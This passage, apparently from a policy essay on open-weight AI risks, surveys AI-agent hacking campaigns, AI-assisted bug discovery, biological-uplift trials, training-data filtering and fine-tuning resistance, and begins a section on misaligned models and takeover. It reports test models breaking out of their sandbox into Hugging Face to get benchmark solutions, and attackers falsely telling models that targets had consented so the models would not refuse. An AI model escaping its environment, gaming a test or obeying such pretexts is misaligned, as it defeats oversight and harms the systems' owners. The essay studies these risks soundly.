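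Ten out of 19 is probably not a typical success rate. NorForge, another security company, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels, and the busiest group behind them had run over 1,100 attack projects. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that about one task in ten reached its goal. Even that rate is worthwhile for an attacker who spends almost no time on each target.

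The same article describes the clearest exception to the pattern of attacks through old flaws. In September, Cairn agents tried for almost a day to break into servers at universities in East Asia, without success. They then found a previously unreported flaw in an open-source program for medical images and used it to get in. Amazon, which investigated the case, found that the operator had given the agents only a list of addresses and a goal. A university that had installed every available fix would still have been vulnerable. But the program was small, and finding a flaw in it is much easier than in software that experts have examined for years.

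ARTEX, an AI framework, appeared on GitHub in July. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen both state-backed and profit-seeking groups use it. These groups include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. Microsoft found no new techniques in ARTEX, but found that it works very quickly. In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to taking data.

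The most widely reported ARTEX campaign was the work of Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, and published counts of its victims range from 9 to more than 200. The counts describe different stages of an attack. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives all of them, from the security company CrowdStrike's report and its comments to the news site CyberScoop:

- Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, starting on 17 October.
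- At about 140 of them, CrowdStrike either confirmed a break-in or had moderate confidence that one had succeeded.
- At nine, it confirmed what the attackers did once inside, including the installation of a hidden way back in.

Vapor Panda certainly broke into nine organisations and probably into about 140. Headlines that it "breached" 140 leave out CrowdStrike's uncertainty about many of them.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to The Vanguard USA, the bureau warned that the harness lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. It cited the theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup that opened the way to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. ARTEX's developer had withdrawn the code on 8 October, but harnesses are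 as hard to recall as model weights. Copies kept spreading, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles on the open internet.

These tools still have limits. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human involved. ARTEX is also easy to notice because it makes hundreds of failed attempts and leaves its own name in files and accounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools give up stealth for speed, but warns that future ones may not.

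But they have probably improved quickly. In early August, Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) described a campaign in which every autonomous attack failed. The hacker succeeded three times by hand, against more than 460 systems. Unit 42 also investigated that campaign, and within weeks it was tracking the Cairn group that breached 10 organisations. The hacker and the group had different targets and tools, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

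### Whether attackers needed downloaded weights

Where investigators have identified the models, the attackers relied mainly on open-weight ones. They may not have downloaded the weights, since DeepSeek and Z.AI also sell access to their models over the internet. An attacker could rent a model this way even if its weights were secret.

The table includes one smaller campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky described in November. The attackers used a harness called CyberStrikeAI.

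| Campaign | Models | Did the attackers run the weights themselves? | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, 19 organisations | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | Unknown | Old or simple |
| Cairn, East Asian universities | Unknown | Unknown | One new flaw |
| ARTEX, South Korean banks | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Possibly | Mostly familiar |
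| CyberStrikeAI, schools and universities | Unknown | Possibly | The first break-in was by hand |

Two news articles suggest that attackers ran model weights privately. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own machines to save money. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the language model in the Kaspersky case ran on the attackers' server, although articles of this kind don't always distinguish a model from the software that calls it.

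Most attackers could have afforded a hosted service. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion, which would cost $280 at an illustrative price of 20 cents per million. The fast mode of Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8 per million according to thezvi, which would bring the total to $11,200 before any discount for repeated text. Some attackers don't pay at all. Amazon found ARTEX users who stole other people's access keys and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

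The FBI said DeepSeek's Flash models were popular because they are capable, fairly cheap and show no visible safeguards when a user describes an attack as a security test. Users don't need to download the models to get any of these advantages. The Cairn group told its models that every target had approved the work, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused.

The hacker behind the South Korean thefts also turned to closed models, using Grok 4.6 and asking Claude to help find places to sell the stolen data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

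A ban on publishing weights would therefore probably have prevented few of these attacks if DeepSeek and Z.AI had kept selling access with the same weak safeguards. Open weights still give attackers a fallback. If both companies started to monitor and ban them, they could move to another host or buy their own hardware, which they couldn't do with a closed model. Open weights also hold prices down. So far, though, the attackers have mostly benefited from cheap models that don't refuse, and open release is only part of the reason those models exist.

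### The PHP flaw of October 2026

The AI involved in the most alarming security incident of the autumn was a closed model used by defenders.

Maintainers of PHP, the language behind about 70 percent of websites, had known of a weakness in its core since 2024. They didn't think anyone could exploit it and couldn't agree on a repair. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models at the PHP Foundation's request. By 11 August it had shown that an attacker could use the weakness to take over a website. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credits GPT-5.6 Sol and adds that OpenAI's own researchers reached the same result the same day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, made its own discovery with AI tools.

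People already knew of the weakness, and AI helped them turn it into a working attack. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that a person chose where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004. A Calif researcher warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. But Wiz thought the attack was close to the limit of what human researchers could work out, and that frontier models had made it much easier, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

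The researchers planned to announce a fix on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and PHP released the fix on the 21st. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to use the flaw against one of its decoy machines on 17 October, and couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of it (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that night.

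Most of the attempts failed. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks later, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the control page open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes a more serious case in which attackers took full control of 25 servers that seemed to belong to the US government. Mass attacks are difficult because an attacker has to know exactly which version of PHP each server runs. Cloudflare had also started blocking the known methods about nine hours before the announcement. Precautions caused much of the harm. In Britain alone, officials took 32 government services offline while they installed the fix.

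ITPro's experts concluded that people had overestimated the threat. The evidence so far supports them, although some break-ins take months to discover. Anyone without the fix is still at risk. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) confirms that the project no longer updates versions 8.1 and older, although its security team published basic fixes for three of those versions, which website owners can build themselves. When the flaw became public, 73 percent of PHP installations ran versions too old for regular support.

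Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations. The number then fell by roughly a million a day to about 29 million. At that pace the fall took some 17 days, which means the number was halving about every 25 days. A four-month head start is long enough if the number halves at least every 28 days, so this was just fast enough. But few flaws get this much publicity, and the owners who haven't yet repaired their installations will probably be slower to do so. The count is also uncertain, because 62 percent of PHP servers don't report their version and some repaired ones still look vulnerable.

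Nobody had managed to exploit the weakness without AI, but that would justify leaving such flaws alone only if attackers couldn't get a similar model. The public could download GLM-5.3 about eight weeks before PHP released its fix. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found this attack, but it had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so hoping that no attacker would look was already a poor policy.

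### How Hugging Face used an open model

The best-known defensive use of an open model was in response to an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises from the University of California, Berkeley. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and broke into its systems to get them, according to *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026).

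Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. They tried closed AI tools first, but the tools' filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse and contain the attack. This account comes from Nvidia, as reported by Quartz (2026). Nvidia was launching an alliance to promote open security tools that week, so it had a reason to stress the failure of closed ones. But the problem it described is real, because someone studying an attack has to ask many of the same questions as someone planning one.

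Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because the model would answer and they could run it themselves. Running it themselves also kept the records of the break-in on their own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models at hacking.

A closed provider could have met the same need by giving Hugging Face a version with fewer filters. Anthropic already offered trusted defenders something similar. But a victim needs help within hours, so the provider must have approved the victim before the attack. Large companies can arrange that, but a small company probably can't, and a model it can download at once may be the only useful one it can get in time.

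### Whether defenders need equal models

The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models. Three days later, the Linux Foundation joined Nvidia's alliance and made a similar case in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

The flaw calculation shows when they are right. Suppose there are 100 flaws, attackers have a 50 percent chance of finding each one, and everyone installs the fixes. If defenders have a worse model and find only 20 percent of the flaws, attackers have 40 they can use. That number falls to 25 if defenders have an equally good model and find 50 percent, and to 5 if they have a much better one and find 90 percent. If only 70 percent of machines get the fixes, the three figures rise to 43, 33 and 19.

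Defenders are therefore much better off matching attackers' AI capability than trailing it, but they are better off still exceeding it, which only a closed model allows. OpenAI bases its policy on this. Its paper *The defender's window is closing* urges defenders to use their head start with frontier models before open weights catch up. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hold this view because it sells frontier models, but the calculation supports the view for defenders who can get access. For those who can't, the alternative to an open model is a filtered one or none.

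*Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) questions whether the model is what matters most. It reports that ordinary commercial models, run in the author's software harness, IronCurtain, could repeat discoveries that people had credited to restricted frontier models. If this is right, defenders can make up for a weaker model with better software, but so can attackers. Withholding the best models would then protect people less than the difference in test scores suggests.

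Changing old keys and passwords and installing published fixes would have stopped much of what Unit 42, Microsoft and CrowdStrike described. Defenders didn't need an advanced model to counter most of this autumn's attacks. Vapor Panda's agents, for example, got into a Greek government body's systems with keys from a 2022 file, and staff there had probably never changed those keys.

Speed is a better reason for defenders to use AI. CrowdStrike says a human attacker typed at most about 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. A security team that reads every alert can't keep up with that pace. Amazon advises companies to let software respond automatically to the clearest signs of an attack, while people supervise the results. A model for that job has to be fast, available and able to examine malicious code without refusing, but it doesn't have to be as capable as the attacker's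 model.

Fixing security flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Calif used AI to find a working attack on PHP in 12 days. The fix took another ten weeks because developers had to make large changes to PHP's core without breaking other people's software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the programme Calif worked under, acknowledges that because of AI, volunteers are receiving more reports than they have time to handle. The programme therefore has security engineers check each finding and help write the fix. Z.AI's scanning service OpenVuln could add to this burden unless its promised audits come with fixes.

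Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* divides security work into finding a flaw, confirming it, coordinating a response and getting the fix to users. It argues that open communities can share these jobs, while a company with closed code has to do them all itself. That works for well-staffed projects such as Linux, but the maintainers of PHP, which is also open source, left a known weakness unrepaired for two years.

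AI may help more by catching flaws before anyone installs the code, because users then don't have to install a fix. Hacktron, which sells automated code review, had found serious flaws in popular open-source projects. It ran its tool on the changes that had introduced them and says the tool caught the critical ones. This is weak evidence, because Hacktron doesn't say how many there were or how often the tool raised false alarms.

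### Exploitation and losses in late 2026

CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Better detection may explain part of the rise, since investigators had by then learned to recognise ARTEX. The figures leave out attacks on organisations that CrowdStrike doesn't observe.

Attackers were already fast before the autumn. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports CrowdStrike's finding that, in the first half of 2026, attackers who used a published exploit broke in within 48 hours of its release in 88 percent of cases. CrowdStrike also found that attacks on previously unknown flaws rose 42 percent from 2024 to 2025. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 only in June 2026, so these trends began without the open models that the Cairn and ARTEX groups used. Some of the autumn's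 increase would probably have happened without them too.

Hacktron cites a more dramatic figure from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers use new flaws. By that count, the median flaw is now exploited 18 hours before it is announced, whereas six years ago the median was a year and a half after. The figure can only cover flaws that attackers actually use, because most reported flaws are never exploited. For more than half of the exploited flaws, defenders who wait for an announcement are now too late.

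None of these figures measures harm. The FBI usually publishes its yearly total of reported losses from internet crime the following spring, so the 2026 figure is not available yet. Even that total will not show how much of the damage involved AI, or which attacks failed because a defender had used a model to fix the flaw first. The evidence so far suggests that attackers have gained more than defenders since the summer, mainly because they can now attack many more badly maintained systems at once. The evidence that open weights caused that gain is much weaker, since most of the attackers could have rented the same models.

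## Biological misuse and safeguards that survive download

Developers can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Britain authorised its first COVID vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and by then about 1.5 million people had died worldwide. Vaccine makers and governments now aim for 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to design.

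A head start over open models also helps defenders less in biology than in software. While open models catch up, a software company can run the best closed model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds. A health ministry can't vaccinate people against every pathogen someone might make, and it doesn't know which one to expect.

The worst case is also worse for a biological attack than for a cyberattack. Computer worms and contagious pathogens can both spread without further effort from the attacker, but a worm's victims can disconnect machines and restore data from backups, whereas deaths from a pathogen are permanent. A single successful biological attack could therefore outweigh hundreds of failed ones, so it matters a great deal how much open models help someone attempting one.

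### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

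Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Too few people succeeded for this difference to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

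The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect of AI on completing the whole sequence. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attacker would find the work harder. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, so a more skilled user might have got more from the same models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

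Above all, the trial's models are old. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-5, came out in August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Open models have since trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability, so people can now download models more capable than any the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to be public.

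### Tests on computers and on paper

AI helps beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices limited their performance. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

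The contrast with the laboratory makes sense because a model can correct a written plan, but it can't steady someone's hand or spot unhealthy-looking cells without a photograph. One researcher recalls, in reflections on the laboratory trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Most of the trial's participants failed even though they could use o3.

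Open models have similar book knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other open models on four tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The expert scores are rough because on most tests each expert answered only questions in their own field.

| Test | Experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
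| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

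That conclusion goes too far. The trial had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure uplift from either. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's combined total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, but outliers matter most if a single success could start an epidemic. With only ten users, one high score is consistent with a true rate of high scorers anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent.

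Researchers have no agreed way to turn such results into a probability of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, which they associated with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast implies that laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs, along with materials, money and the intent to kill.

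### How far incompetence protects people

Past attackers have mostly been bad at using biological weapons. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, finds their record somewhat reassuring and adds that the classic agents, such as anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, don't scale to very large attacks. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support his view. The Japanese cult had money and university-trained scientists, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. When it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used a chemical weapon.

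The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, which is a reason not to rely on biological attacks failing. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent years studying anthrax at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, he succeeded where others had failed largely because of his skill, which a capable model might give to other attackers.

The record also mostly covers agents that don't spread from person to person, so it provides little evidence about an attack with one that does. The trials so far have involved novices. A trained biologist who lacks one particular skill might gain more from a model than a beginner who lacks all of them, and would be better at noticing its mistakes. Alexander's answer is that smaller attacks would give warning, but that depends on attempts being frequent enough.

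### What developers' risk ratings mean

A model that refuses harmful requests looks safer than it will be after someone removes the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI therefore tested a version it had deliberately made more dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to make the model as capable as they could by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and letting it browse the web.

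The result was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly. OpenAI considered this when deciding to publish the weights.

This is the right kind of test for an open model because it measures something close to what an attacker could build. Its result is a minimum, though, because an attacker might later find a better training method or better data, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if that happens. The test also compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either would help someone in a laboratory.

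Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open models. The company's account of the biological tests doesn't mention a version fine-tuned for harm. Beam refuses more dangerous requests than most open models, so refusals may explain part of its users' low scores, and a user could train those refusals away. The rating also uses the marginal-risk method, with existing open models as the baseline, so small increases in risk could add up over a series of "Limited" ratings.

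Anthropic asks more directly whether its closed models could help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop such weapons, and warned that ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be impossible. Developers of closed models can add monitoring when they are unsure, but developers of open models have to decide before they publish.

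Reflection AI's favourable rating and Anthropic's doubtful one don't contradict each other, because Reflection AI compared Beam with models already available, whereas Anthropic judged its model's absolute ability. James Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who explains that more testing may not settle the matter because current tests can reveal danger but can't prove safety.

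### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Many open models fail to refuse most dangerous biological requests, even before anyone alters them. Reflection AI tested 398 such requests on 13 models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent, Beam 64.6 percent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 percent. The other ten, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each refused at most 35.9 percent. Better refusals would stop some casual misuse, but fine-tuning can remove them cheaply because the knowledge is still in the weights.

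A developer can instead keep the model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They used an AI model to list terms typical of papers on dangerous biology.
2. They scanned the training text for documents that contained two or more of those terms.
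3. In the strict version, they removed every such document, about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier read the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back the harmless ones.

The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. Without a list of answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biology with possible weapons uses. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

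O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material filtered out of their training data. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is the strongest published result of its kind, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the models, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips.

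Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle, but O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data might be. The harmless substitute they used for weapons knowledge had cost more than $200,000 to create, including its tests. An attacker would have to assemble dangerous material, which takes expertise that novices lack, though nobody has measured how much expertise is needed.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models questions along with abstracts that contained the answers, the models did well. They point out that someone with such a search tool could also find the information directly. But that person would still need to understand it, and explaining difficult papers to beginners is one of the things language models do best.

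### Does filtering work on large models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models might work out the filtered-out facts from the remaining text. However, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as models grew, though their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

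However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's researchers found one kind of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, a bigger model. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal. Developers rarely say how much data they removed or how, so outsiders can't tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

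Another worry is that a model can't refuse a dangerous request if it doesn't know enough to recognize the danger. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that removing individual tokens from the training data can avoid this problem. Models filtered this way learned to refuse questions about the missing subject better than unfiltered models did. Removing whole documents made refusals harder to teach.

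Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the training data for the open version of ESM3 excludes many viral proteins. Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of the abilities its developers had wanted to limit. Nobody knows how much protection remained, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

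Developers of general-purpose models still vary in how they filter training data. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from Beam's training data, but put off filtering for specific dangers until future models.

### Why the method suits biology better than hacking

Filtering the training text works when the unwanted ability depends on precise facts from a small part of it, as some dangerous biology does. A model can explain how cells work and help with most medical research without being trained on the specialised literature on altering a pandemic virus.

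Hacking depends much more on general skill than biological misuse does. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. Repairing the flaw takes the same ability. A developer who removed all the training data that teaches it would get a poor programming assistant that was no use to defenders either. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

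The limit also applies to tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out biology text.

Leaving knowledge out of a model has a drawback even in biology, because virologists and vaccine researchers need some of it. A closed provider can offer that knowledge to approved users only. With an open model, a scientist can supply the papers or fine-tune the model, but so can anyone else who has the material.

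### Training that resists alteration

Some researchers train models to perform badly on dangerous subjects. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous material. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, this stopped models from using information supplied in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. But when circuit breaking was used without filtering, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, so a company could remove the protection by accident. The two methods worked best together, although no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant papers.

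Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, start earlier, during the main training. Ordinary training moves each weight so that the error $L$ falls. On the text they want the model not to learn, they reverse the sign:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Each such step makes the model worse at predicting that text. These steps alternate with normal training on filtered text. In a test on medical knowledge with a one-billion-weight model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as when filtering was the only safeguard.

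That is a large gain for a simple change, but Glarou and Jaggi removed medical knowledge in general, which most users would want to keep. They also tested only a small model. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attack expensive. A twentyfold increase in cost would stop many lone attackers, but probably not a state.

### Defences that work whoever holds the model

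No safeguard in a model's weights is certain to hold, so other defences target the materials an attacker needs or the spread of disease. These also work against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all, and most of them reduce harm from natural epidemics too.

**DNA-synthesis screening** comes first in the sequence of an attack. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have done this voluntarily since 2009. The system has serious gaps. In a 2024 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

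AI makes screening harder. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents beat the typical expert on a test of designing orders that screening software would miss. But screening tools, unlike vaccines, can be improved with software updates. In 2025, scientists at Microsoft reported that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins had got past several screening tools, and that improved versions of the tools caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work.

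The bigger weakness is that an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that do. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. A law would also have to cover the desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

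**Early detection** limits how far a disease spreads before anyone responds, though it can't prevent an attack. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak two weeks sooner means responding to about an eleventh as many cases, since $2^{14/4}\approx 11$. The United States has monitored sewage nationally since 2020, but mostly for a list of diseases that might not include an engineered pathogen. Some projects, including one at SecureBio, instead read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common, but they cover far fewer places.

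**Clean indoor air** works without anyone identifying the pathogen, if it spreads through the air. A standard model gives the chance of infection in a shared room as

$$P = 1-e^{-k/Q},$$

where $Q$ is the supply of clean air and $k$ depends on such things as how long people stay and how many are infectious. If the chance is 20 percent, tripling the clean air cuts it to about 7 percent. Owners can do this with ventilation or filters. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills microbes but barely penetrates skin, might do it more cheaply, though researchers are still studying the ozone they produce. American engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it binds a building's owner only where local rules adopt it, and few buildings have the lamps.

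Protective equipment is the defence a government could have ready soonest, because factories already make it. Good masks would let doctors, power workers and food suppliers keep working while scientists develop a vaccine. In January 2022 the US government gave away 400 million N95 masks from a reserve of about 750 million, leaving about one per American. Disposable masks usually last about five years in storage, so any left from the 2020 and 2021 purchases are now expiring. Reusable respirators last much longer, but few workplaces outside industry keep enough for all their staff.

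## Whether misaligned open models could be held in check

Masks and clean air would protect people just as well if the attacker were an AI system acting against everyone's wishes. A model is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Criminals can misuse an aligned model, but a misaligned one could do harm without being asked.

Alexander accepted on Astral Codex Ten that nobody can permanently align an open model, because anyone can retrain it. He still thinks open weights add little to the danger of an AI takeover. He says nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists with open models to undo. If those companies did learn to align their models, those models would be about six months ahead of the best open ones and could use that time to warn people, prepare and plan. He expects the balance between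 attack and defence to favour them afterwards too.

His point about the present shows just that open models aren't the only danger. An uncontrolled closed model at least starts out on machines whose owner can turn them off. His claim about the future depends first on how much a six-month lead helps.

### What six months are worth

Researchers often rate a model by the longest task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If that length doubles every $d$ months and open models lag by $L$ months, closed models can do tasks that are longer by a factor of

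$$2^{L/d}.$$

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a doubling time of roughly seven months in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The table also shows two faster rates.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32 |

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the best closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the best open model when open models lag by four months, and about 2.8 times as long when they lag by six. With a six-month lag, when the best closed model could do a 40-hour task, the best open one could do a task of about 14 hours.

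That lead alone wouldn't stop an attack. If breaking into a power company takes ten hours of work, an open model with a 14-hour range will succeed more often than not, unless someone has already fixed the company's systems. The lead is valuable mainly because a closed model could have found the same vulnerability six months earlier. Defenders can use closed models to learn in advance what open models will be able to do, but not what a misaligned one will try to do. To learn that, someone has to test the open model itself, and Z.AI's partners had about two weeks with GLM-5.3 before everyone else could download it.

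Developers also need the lead for their own safety work. Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing code and science could make the race so close that no developer could win it while using a safety method that takes time or reduces performance. He thought openness about safety techniques was more likely to do good. If a company is six months ahead of open models and spends four of those months making sure its new model is aligned, the model has only two months to help anyone else prepare before open models catch up. The loss would be smaller if open models also slowed down, which might happen because they partly learn from closed ones.

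### The strategy-stealing assumption

Alexander doesn't explain why the aligned side would keep its advantage once open models caught up on a given ability. One possible reason comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano built on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor.

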